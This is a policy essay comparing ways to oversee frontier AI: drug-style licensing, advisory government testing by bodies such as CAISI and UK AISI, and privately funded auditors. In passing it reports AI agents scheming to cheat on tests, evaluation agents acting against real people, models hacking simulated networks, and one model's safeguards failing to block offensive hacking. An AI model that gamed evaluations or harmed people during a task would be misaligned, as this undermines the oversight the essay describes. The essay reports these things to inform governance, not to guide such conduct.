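People who want an agency that can block AI releases nearly always mention the FDA. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to show that it is safe and works. The company pays for laboratory and animal studies, then usually for three phases of human trials, and sends the results to the FDA. Reviewers there check the data, often rerun the statistical analyses, and may inspect the trial sites. A standard review takes about ten months.

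When an American company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the application would have taken effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept declaring the application incomplete and asking for more data until doctors abroad traced severe birth defects in thousands of babies to the drug. In 1962 Congress changed the law to keep a drug off the market until the FDA approves it. Warner's July bill would treat AI roughly as the law treated drugs before 1962, with release after a fixed waiting period, but without the power to object that the FDA had.

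The main attraction of such an agency for AI is that developers would bear the burden of proof. As the AI Now Institute puts it, companies would have to vet their systems before public release rather than after. Missing or careless tests would then count against the developer.

The FDA also learns from reviewing every serious applicant's data, including failures that companies would rather not publicise. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared 74 antidepressant studies registered with the FDA with what had appeared in medical journals, and found that 31% were unpublished. Nearly all the studies with good results had been published, but most of those with poor or doubtful results were missing or had been written up as successes. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought the drugs worked better than they did, while the FDA's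 reviewers had the full record.

An AI authority could learn in the same way. If it saw every frontier developer's tests, it could notice that one company had barely tried to draw out its model's abilities, or that several had found the same weakness. This is a good but incomplete answer to those who say the government knows too little to regulate AI, since only part of the expertise would come from doing the work. The FDA's reviewers could read a clinical trial before they had thousands on file, and a new AI authority would likewise need people who could already tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

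The comparison with drug approval is imperfect because it is unclear what the evidence about an AI model should show. A drug company applies to treat a particular disease in particular patients at a particular dose, and the trial measures an agreed outcome, such as whether patients survive for five years. A general model has no such list of uses, and there is no agreed measure of its safety. Doctors prescribe approved drugs for other conditions, so the FDA does not control every use, but its review starts with a specific one. The FDA can also weigh a drug's risks against its benefits for the same patients, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model.

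Unlike a drug, an AI model can also gain abilities after approval. Developers update their models, customers connect them to new tools, and a larger computing budget can bring out abilities that testers did not see. A clinical trial can estimate how often a drug harms ordinary patients, but a model's safeguards have to hold against people who are looking for a prompt that gets past them. The state lawmakers' statement also mentions reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, which a drug cannot do.

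A ten-month review would also keep many models off the market until better ones had replaced them. Companies would lose money, and the public would miss any benefits from using those models in medicine, security and other fields.

These differences rule out a close copy of the FDA, but approval based on set thresholds for a few severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or escape from human control, might still work. Altman proposed this kind of approval in 2023. The thresholds would serve as rather crude endpoints. The agency would certify only that a model had stayed below certain danger levels in tests of a certain quality. That is much less than the FDA certifies about a drug, and officials would have to make sure the public did not take it as a promise of safety.

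### Companies that ask for regulation

In June 2026 Anthropic supported giving the government a statutory power to block releases. It had a practical reason to want a law, because Commerce Department export controls had led it to temporarily suspend all access to its newest models that month. A company in that position might well prefer an authority that has to follow published criteria, explain its decisions and face judicial review.

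Some Democrats had a similar complaint about the administration. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes an August letter in which five senators objected to unpredictable oversight and unclear standards for judging a model's risk to national security. If officials are going to hold up releases anyway, a statute could make the practice more predictable. Thierer's worry about officials punishing "politically unfavored" companies can support this argument as well as his own, though a badly written law would give officials more power to punish companies they dislike.

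Thierer and Chilson raised the usual objection, that large firms welcome licensing because it burdens smaller rivals more. The AI Now Institute, which has no sympathy for the big developers, also warns that FDA-style oversight could lead to capture and "check-box certification", where a company completes the paperwork and gets a government seal that means little.

Limiting the law to frontier models answers part of this objection. Only a few companies build them, and Stan's account of the Senate draft names Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A start-up that adapts an older model for accountants would not need permission. The objection still applies to a company trying to catch up with those three, because it would need a license just as it began to threaten them. Congress could reduce the burden by paying for the government's tests with public funds and setting a deadline for decisions. It could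 not remove the burden entirely without exempting newcomers from review, and their models could be as dangerous as anyone else's.

A company's self-interest does not show that its proposal is wrong. Anthropic, for example, may benefit from a licensing law that also prevents a disaster. But self-interest is a good reason for Congress not to let the companies choose the tests or set the thresholds.

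## The case for an expert body that tests and advises

If the companies should not choose the tests or set the thresholds, someone in government has to be able to do both. Supporters of an advisory body want to build that ability first and add the power to block a release later, if at all. UK AISI already tests and advises in this way, and so does CAISI on a smaller scale.

Much of the case rests on what happened in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 turned out to be far better at hacking than earlier models. According to IFP (the Institute for Progress, a think tank), the government had heard warnings for over a year and was still largely unprepared. The White House hastily put together a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs into an impromptu meeting. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which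 defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. Officials did not yet know what the model could do, so a veto would have been of little use to them.

The idea also appeals to people who want AI to advance quickly. In May 2026, Kevin Frazier, whose plan for private evaluators came up earlier, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that leading the world in AI would take both faster models and breakthroughs in testing and securing them.

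### Why start with advice

An advisory body could start work soon, because CAISI already exists and needs no new legal powers to test models that companies agree to share. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger version called CAISI+. In the first six months, the centre would borrow classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories and agree on emergency procedures with companies. It would then gain special hiring powers and a reporting line to the National Security Council, and construction of a secure computing facility would begin after about a year.

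That facility would take the longest to set up. It could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models. But anyone who examines a model's weights has to hold a copy of them, which foreign intelligence services would like to steal. The Federation concedes that CAISI+ could not safely host the weights without a secure enough facility. So only tests that can run on a company's computers or borrowed ones could start soon.

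Supporters also expect companies to be more open with a tester than with a licensing authority. Admitting to a weak safeguard gives a licensing authority a reason to refuse approval, while a tester may help the developer fix it. American aviation works on a similar principle. Pilots report their own errors to NASA, which has no power over them, and the regulator generally does not use those reports to punish anyone.

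There is some evidence for this in AI. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none from CAISI. Neither body has a veto, so the lack of one can't be the whole explanation, and UK AISI's much larger staff probably matters too. A company with something to hide can also refuse to share its model with a body that only tests and advises, whereas a licensing authority could require it to.

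Another argument for an advisory body is that its false alarms do less harm than a licensing authority's. If a tester wrongly concludes that a model is dangerous, the company can publish a reply and release the model anyway, though it may lose some customers. A licensing authority that made the same error would keep a useful product off the market. Advice has no such advantage when the tester misses a real danger, because the model is released under either system and the public may be falsely reassured by the test.

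Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, agents in UK AISI's cyber evaluation acted against real people. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had given the models open internet access and switched off some safety filters. Tests are informative because they give models this kind of access.

Finally, one team's knowledge could serve many agencies. In August 2026 IFP proposed making CAISI the government's hub for AI expertise. CAISI would supply evaluations to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for biological risks, to CISA and the NSA for cyber risks, and to the Treasury for financial risks. This is a fairly good answer to Thierer and Chilson's point that judging a use of AI takes knowledge of the field where it is used. The Treasury would still apply its own knowledge of banking, but it would not need to hire a team to find out what a new model can do.

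Both groups want the adviser to have direct access to top government officials. IFP would give CAISI a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and place some of its staff inside the AI companies. Those staff would learn a great deal, but they might also come to see risks as the companies do. The Federation would make the director of CAISI+ the president's principal adviser on AI risks, able to put warnings in the President's Daily Brief and call emergency meetings of National Security Council committees. The director would have a lot of access for the head of an office inside a standards institute, but no power to stop a release.

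They differ on what should come later. IFP warns against a new regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. The Federation wants the White House to study whether the government needs further powers, such as the subpoena power the National Transportation Safety Board has.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump adopted a version of this approach on 2 June 2026. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to produce two things.

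Officials had to set up a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests of how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask the government whether a model still in development counted as covered. If it did, the company could give officials access for up to 30 days before it planned to release the model to "other trusted partners", and officials would help choose those partners. The aim was to strengthen critical infrastructure. A power company with early access, for example, could look for security flaws in its own systems before attackers had the same tool.

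The 30 days end when the model is released to these partners, which may be well before the public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company that offers three days still takes part. Under its last provision, the section cannot be read to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

This is narrower than what IFP and the Federation want. The benchmarks cover hacking but not biological weapons or loss of human control. The order does not name CAISI, although it requires consulting the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because developers could train their models on published tests and attackers could learn from them. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tests measure the right things.

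The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds practical doubts about the order. The order provides no new money and does not define a covered frontier model. It could miss important models if major developers stay out, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Federal systems holding sensitive details about models would also give hackers a new target.

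The draft order due to be signed on 21 May reportedly allowed a longer review period of 90 days. The White House postponed the signing ceremony over concerns about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026), in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, cite a Politico report that the White House withdrew the draft after David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, urged the president to reconsider. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). By UK AISI's estimates, 14 days would be enough for automated tests and perhaps a little manual work. Thirty days allows for both, but full red teaming could still take longer.

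On 4 August the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies, but had no plans to publish it. In Forlini (2026), *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* points out that companies outside the process, researchers and allied governments would have to guess how the policy worked.

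The known details come from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework*. They said the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those abilities or risks. Officials from several offices would take part in each review. The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to the final product but leaves less time to fix anything.

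The framework reportedly leaves out open models and does not restrict them once they are public. Restrictions would achieve little by then, so examining a model before release is more valuable when the model is open than when it is closed.

### What a useful report would contain

An advisory body's usefulness depends on its reports. A warning that a model "poses elevated cyber risks" would not help a hospital decide whether to replace an old server this month. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, is the best public example of a more helpful report, although it would need a few additions.

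A report should start by describing the tests. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, from non-expert to expert. It also gave the model a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where taking full control requires 32 steps. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

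In the institute's tests, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to take over the simulated network, which it did in three of its ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The institute had been running such tests since 2023, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out, so it could check whether Mythos was really a big advance on earlier models.

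The report also needs to explain how uncertain the results are. Ten attempts is a small sample. If the attempts were independent, three successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. UK AISI did not give such a range, but it did explain the test's other limits. The network had no active defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the testers had given it initial access to the network. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but said it could not tell how the model would do against good defenses. Scores were still rising when the token budget ran out, so the model's full ability was probably higher.

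Reports like this go out of date quickly. Mythos Preview had failed on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower. According to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026), in May a newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six, up from three. Luck alone could explain the rise on The Last Ones, but the report on the earlier version was clearly no longer a reliable guide to what the model could do. UK AISI has also had to revise its estimate of the trend. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that to 4.7 months. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) then reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had beaten both trends, and that it was unclear whether their results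 marked a new, faster trend.

The April report did not cover safeguards. A joint assessment in July did, even though the administration had reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments the month before. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model took over the same simulated network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In another set of 41 tasks, it achieved no full exploits, while leading American models managed 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But Park (2026) reported in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* that its safeguards failed to block offensive hacking. Readers need the findings on both capabilities and safeguards, because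 a weaker model that helps anyone who asks may be more dangerous in practice than a stronger one that mostly refuses.

The Kimi assessment also shows an advantage of advice over licensing. It came out four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. An American licensing rule could not have stopped the publication, but two governments could still warn people.

The last part is recommendations, which should follow from the findings and be addressed to someone who can carry them out. The second row of this table summarises the public advice for organisations in general from UK AISI's April report. The other two rows illustrate what a fuller report might add.

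| Who should act | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Give the model to defenders first, watch for users who direct it at networks they do not own, and have the safeguards tested before a wider release | The model took over a simulated network in three of ten attempts |
| Infrastructure operators | Install security updates regularly, limit who can reach each system, configure systems securely and keep full logs | The model succeeded against weak defences |
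| Government agencies | Look for public systems as weakly defended as the test network, and pay for tests against active defenders | Nobody yet knew how the model would do against good defences |

An expert body would have to keep its advice about weaknesses in one model's safeguards private, but it could publish advice that applies to every developer. In October 2026, UK AISI published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need.

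### Writing CAISI into law

CAISI has no statute, so a future administration could close it or change its job. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give it a legal basis. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June with four colleagues, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0. The bill would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI.

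The bill as introduced mostly describes what CAISI already does, and testing would stay voluntary. The centre would have 180 days to define frontier systems. Its director would join any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, much as IFP and the Federation want. The bill would not give the director power to make or enforce rules.

One clause would put the argument about openness into law by exempting what a developer tells CAISI from freedom-of-information requests and barring federal, state, local and tribal governments from using it to regulate the company's related activities. Companies would probably then share more. But if a company told CAISI about a serious weakness, the agencies that CAISI is supposed to help might not be able to act on it. It is also unclear whether the ban would cover what CAISI learned from its own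 tests of a model the company supplied.

The bill has other limits. CAISI could publish its evaluations but would not have to. It could hire only 15 experts outside the normal federal pay rules, and the law would expire after five years. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte proposed removing the hiring cap and raising the budget, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee did expand the centre's duties to include work on standards for AI agents and tracking how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Like the other pending bills, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

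The bill would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether CAISI should leave NIST. Obernolte's earlier draft with Lori Trahan, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have moved CAISI elsewhere in the Commerce Department. According to Cybersecurity Dive, that draft would also have let CAISI certify outside auditors. This power would have made it more than an adviser.

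Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI out of Commerce altogether, to the Department of Energy, Defense or State, according to Transformer. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which may conflict with publishing warnings about an American company's best product. Energy has supercomputers and experience with national security. IFP would rather keep CAISI in Commerce, which also houses the government's leading semiconductor experts and the office that handles AI export controls. Sharing a department with the export control office also has a drawback, because a company may be less frank with a tester whose department can take its model off the market.

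The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded laboratory to support the Commerce Department, partly because federal hiring rules make it hard to recruit technical experts quickly. CAISI's place in government may change before Congress decides, since Reuters reported in October that officials from the centre were to move to the White House.

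### When a voluntary review stops being voluntary

Critics of regulation worry that companies will not really be free to refuse. The White House denied in June that it was overseeing AI models, saying such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The law firm Ropes & Gray was less sure in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), which described the order as "voluntary in form" but pointed to the mechanisms it created, including a review period that the government manages.

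Companies could face pressure to take part for several reasons. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, note that the order sets no penalty for staying out, but they think a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts or to become a trusted partner with early access to other companies' models. Taft's lawyers add that taking part may become an industry norm, and that the secret benchmarks may influence what the government buys.

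Companies had also seen the June export controls keep Anthropic's newest models off the market until Anthropic strengthened their security. OpenAI then worked closely with officials before launching GPT-5.6 on 9 July. OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, but a company deciding whether to refuse a voluntary review would surely have considered what happened to Anthropic.

The clause ruling out compulsory licensing, which defenders of the order can cite, offers companies less protection than it seems to. It limits only how officials may read one section of the order, so it does not affect export controls or other existing powers. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that felt coerced would have to sue under some other law.

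A better reply is that the government can put pressure on companies without a testing body. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decision to restrict Anthropic's models, even though it seems to have tested one of them days earlier. Closing CAISI would leave the export controls in place and give the officials who use them less information. Publishing the framework would help companies more, because they could then hold officials to its terms.

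Others, including Hawley, think the review should be openly compulsory. One compromise is to require every frontier developer to let CAISI test its models before release but leave the release decision to the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines such a plan and finds that a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed the testing deadline. The requirement would therefore have little effect unless CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

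## The case for private auditors and an industry-funded standards body

People who favour private auditing doubt that CAISI will ever have the staff to test every frontier release, and don't think it needs to. Most people who can test these models work for AI companies or independent evaluators. The government could leave the testing to them and check that they do it honestly and well, much as it does with company accounts.

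The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which a former chief AI officer of the NSA wrote with two colleagues, says that expertise has increasingly consolidated in the private sector. An industry-funded body could offer salaries closer to those the companies pay, whereas the House bill on CAISI would let the centre hire only 15 experts outside the normal federal pay rules. Private evaluators can also get good access. The law professor Stavros Gadinis reports that METR, an independent evaluator, had a month in the spring of 2026 with unreleased models at four companies. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the year before. (The companies could have given a government body a month too, so this shows that private testing is workable but not that it is better.)

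The weak point of private auditing is government supervision, because an official who can't tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one can only check that the paperwork is complete. Supervising auditors should take fewer experts than doing the testing, but those experts would need to be about as good as the testers, and governments are short of them.

### How FINRA works

Most plans of this kind start from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It is a private non-profit corporation, but a firm that wants to sell securities to the public generally has to join.

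The brokerage firms that FINRA oversees pay for it through annual fees, which depend largely on their revenue and number of brokers, and through fees on trades and registrations. FINRA also keeps the fines it collects.

Its examiners visit each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. They also investigate complaints and suspicious trades. They can demand records and question staff under oath, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. No AI evaluator has comparable power. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements.

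FINRA's board approves draft rules and files them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC publishes most drafts for comment and then approves or rejects them. It can also change FINRA's existing rules and inspect FINRA. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

FINRA does the daily work of overseeing brokers, while a government agency has final authority. This arrangement suits an industry with thousands of firms and detailed rules about how to treat customers, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers and few settled rules. FINRA loses little fee income when it expels a dishonest broker, whereas an AI body with six members might lose a sixth of its income by expelling one.

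Security is also a problem. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that FINRA's examiners have never had to guard findings that mattered to national security. A body with early access to every company's models would soon have such findings, and foreign spies would target it.

### How the designs differ

| Design | Who would do the assessing | Who would oversee them |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's Frontier AI Standards Body | One industry-funded body with a board of technical experts | The federal government |
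| Treasury-backed plan | One body, with standards shaped by AI companies and Wall Street | Probably the SEC |
| Gadinis's accounting model | Private auditors, who would all use one written standard | In accounting, public regulators can veto appointments to the board that writes the standard |
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed private verification organisations | CAISI |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | Accredited private auditors | A federal clearinghouse, which would also assign the auditors |

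Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his plan on 14 July 2026. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the new body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the body would develop its tests with government agencies and national laboratories. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan. These rivals rarely agree, and their shared support may mean that they consider the plan a fair compromise or that they expect the regulator to be lenient.

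Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. People familiar with the plan said the new body would report to the SEC, though Gadinis later wrote that it would report to a Treasury official. AI companies wanted more predictable treatment after June's export controls, and Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking. Both would help set the standards. This is a useful difference from FINRA, because banks are likely victims of a dangerous model and have their own reasons to want strict tests. But the plan left open how to pay for the body, what assessments it would make and what role the SEC would play.

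In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Gadinis argues that AI companies already have safety frameworks and internal reviews, but nobody independent checks whether they follow them. He would have one group write the standard and another check companies against it. He prefers this model to a federal regulator partly because a president could control the regulator.

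His example is accounting. In 1973 the profession's own bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for about 25 years it was, in his word, a "club". The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a board of full-time members replaced the committee. They had to leave their firms, and their salaries came from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not the standards it writes. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards. The United States uses similar standards written by its own private board.

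The history supports Gadinis's claim that a private body can write rules the world accepts. But the body became independent only after more than a quarter of a century, and only under pressure from a government agency. That is a long time in AI, where companies release new frontier models every few months. Evaluators also still disagree about how to measure a model's abilities, whereas accountants in 1973 largely knew how to add up a company's assets.

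Good standards do not guarantee good auditors either. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, while earning more from it for consulting than for the audit. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them. If AI auditing followed the accounting model, it would probably need a similar inspector as well as a board to write the standards.

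The Great American AI Act draft would give much of that job to CAISI, which would license the private organisations that verify developers' work. Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four other House members released it on 4 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety framework covering whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk" and how the company protects unreleased weights, responds to serious incidents and manages the risks of using models internally. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in property damage. Breaking the safety rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

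CAISI could influence every audit in this system without testing each model itself, because an auditor that lost its licence would lose its business. But the framework would describe the thresholds the developer had used, so the public would learn very little from an audit that only confirmed that a company followed its own lax framework.

Much of the early criticism was about a separate clause that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

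In September the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a federal clearinghouse that would assign an auditor to each audit, so that AI companies could no longer shop around for a lenient one. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and collect fees from companies that opted in to help pay for the audits. The proposal's weakness is that participation would be voluntary, so a company that expected a bad report would have a strong reason to stay out unless customers, insurers or the law made that expensive.

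### The White House Accord

The version that companies have agreed to is much looser. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated a draft, according to reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

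The text runs to fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from hacking other systems.
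- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Banks organise their risk controls in a similar way. The Accord covers training as well as release, so in principle it applies to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

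The Accord also requires less of the auditor than most of the other plans do. Hassabis's body would test the model, while an auditor under the Accord assesses the company's controls. A company with excellent monitoring could still release a model that helps people make weapons if it chose to accept that risk.

The Accord had no penalties and, at first, no deadlines. The companies agreed to some deadlines on 3 December, when they met the White House task force that oversees the Accord, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee to review compliance, according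 to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Oddly, the companies will hire auditors a month before the standards have to exist. The standards will also be internal, so auditors could assess the six companies against six different lists. After California registered AI auditors, Gadinis asked in September, "But what are they inspecting against?" The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, which might eventually solve this problem.

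The White House has not announced how anyone outside the companies would check their compliance. Trump said in September that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman lead the task force he announced in October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The FTC could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deception, but that would be an unusual use of its powers over a pledge that Trump calls "morally binding". The FTC would also first have to find out that a company had broken the pledge.

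The people involved disagree about how much the Accord settles. In Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, David Sacks treats it as proof that the companies are "accepting responsibility", while Amodei calls it only "a start". The Accord says that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. The companies had already taken or promised some of those steps. Still, six competitors have accepted in writing that an outsider should check their work, and Congress could build on that.

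### The credit-rating agencies

Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor. The Council on Foreign Relations says the closest analogy to companies funding their own evaluators is how credit-rating agencies made money before the 2008 financial crisis.

The rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began instead to charge the companies and banks whose bonds they rated. By the 2000s a bank that had bundled thousands of home loans into a security could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. An agency that was too strict lost the fee to a competitor. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

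Apart from the problem with fees, the rating agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country, so even an honest agency using them would have given bad ratings. Many financial rules also relied on ratings, so investors had reason to buy a triple-A security whether or not they believed the rating. Similarly, customers and insurers might demand an official AI safety certificate without looking closely at the tests behind it.

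In some ways the AI market looks worse. An auditor with only six possible clients has a strong reason not to offend any of them. Even an evaluator that takes no money depends on the company for access to its next model, and could lose that access by publishing a harsh report.

AI auditors do have one advantage, because outsiders can expose some of their mistakes quickly. A mortgage security might take years to fail, but if an auditor says a model's safeguards are strong and an amateur breaks them a week later, everyone can see the mistake. This should keep auditors fairly honest about safeguards. It does much less to keep them honest about the risk of rare disasters, since years could pass before a disaster exposed a careless audit.

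### Keeping the money away from the judgement

The Council on Foreign Relations proposes that only money from outside the industry fund the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies pay for shared testing tools that every evaluator could use. This is stricter than American accounting, where listed companies largely fund the standards board through a compulsory fee. The accounting model may be good enough, since a company can't withhold the fee when it dislikes a standard. A standards body on that model would also be easier to fund than one that depends on charities or Congress.

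Another safeguard is to give most board seats to people from outside the industry, as FINRA does. The Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift", in which these public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. An AI board would face this problem from the start, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope for a job there. The board could exclude them all, but its remaining members might then struggle to understand the staff's reports.

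The best evidence is for auditors who are assigned to companies rather than chosen by them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly selected half the plants, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

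The experiment changed several things at once, so the assignment of auditors may not explain the whole result. Measuring smoke from a chimney is far easier than measuring what a model can do, and someone rechecking an AI audit would need access to the model similar to the original auditor's. But the result fits the Federation of American Scientists' design closely and suggests that auditors who know the truth may still not report it when the client picks them.

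In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign a credit rating agency to rate each new complex security, rather than let the issuer choose one. The final law told the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never put such a system in place. AI companies that like choosing their own auditors will probably also resist having them assigned.

### A regulator in all but name

A private body can avoid federal pay scales and still have most of the powers that opponents of a new agency object to. In the later stage of Hassabis's plan, developers would have to go through the standards body before deploying a frontier model in the United States. If the body could also fail a model, that would be pre-release approval, and the body's private status would make little difference to a company waiting to deploy.

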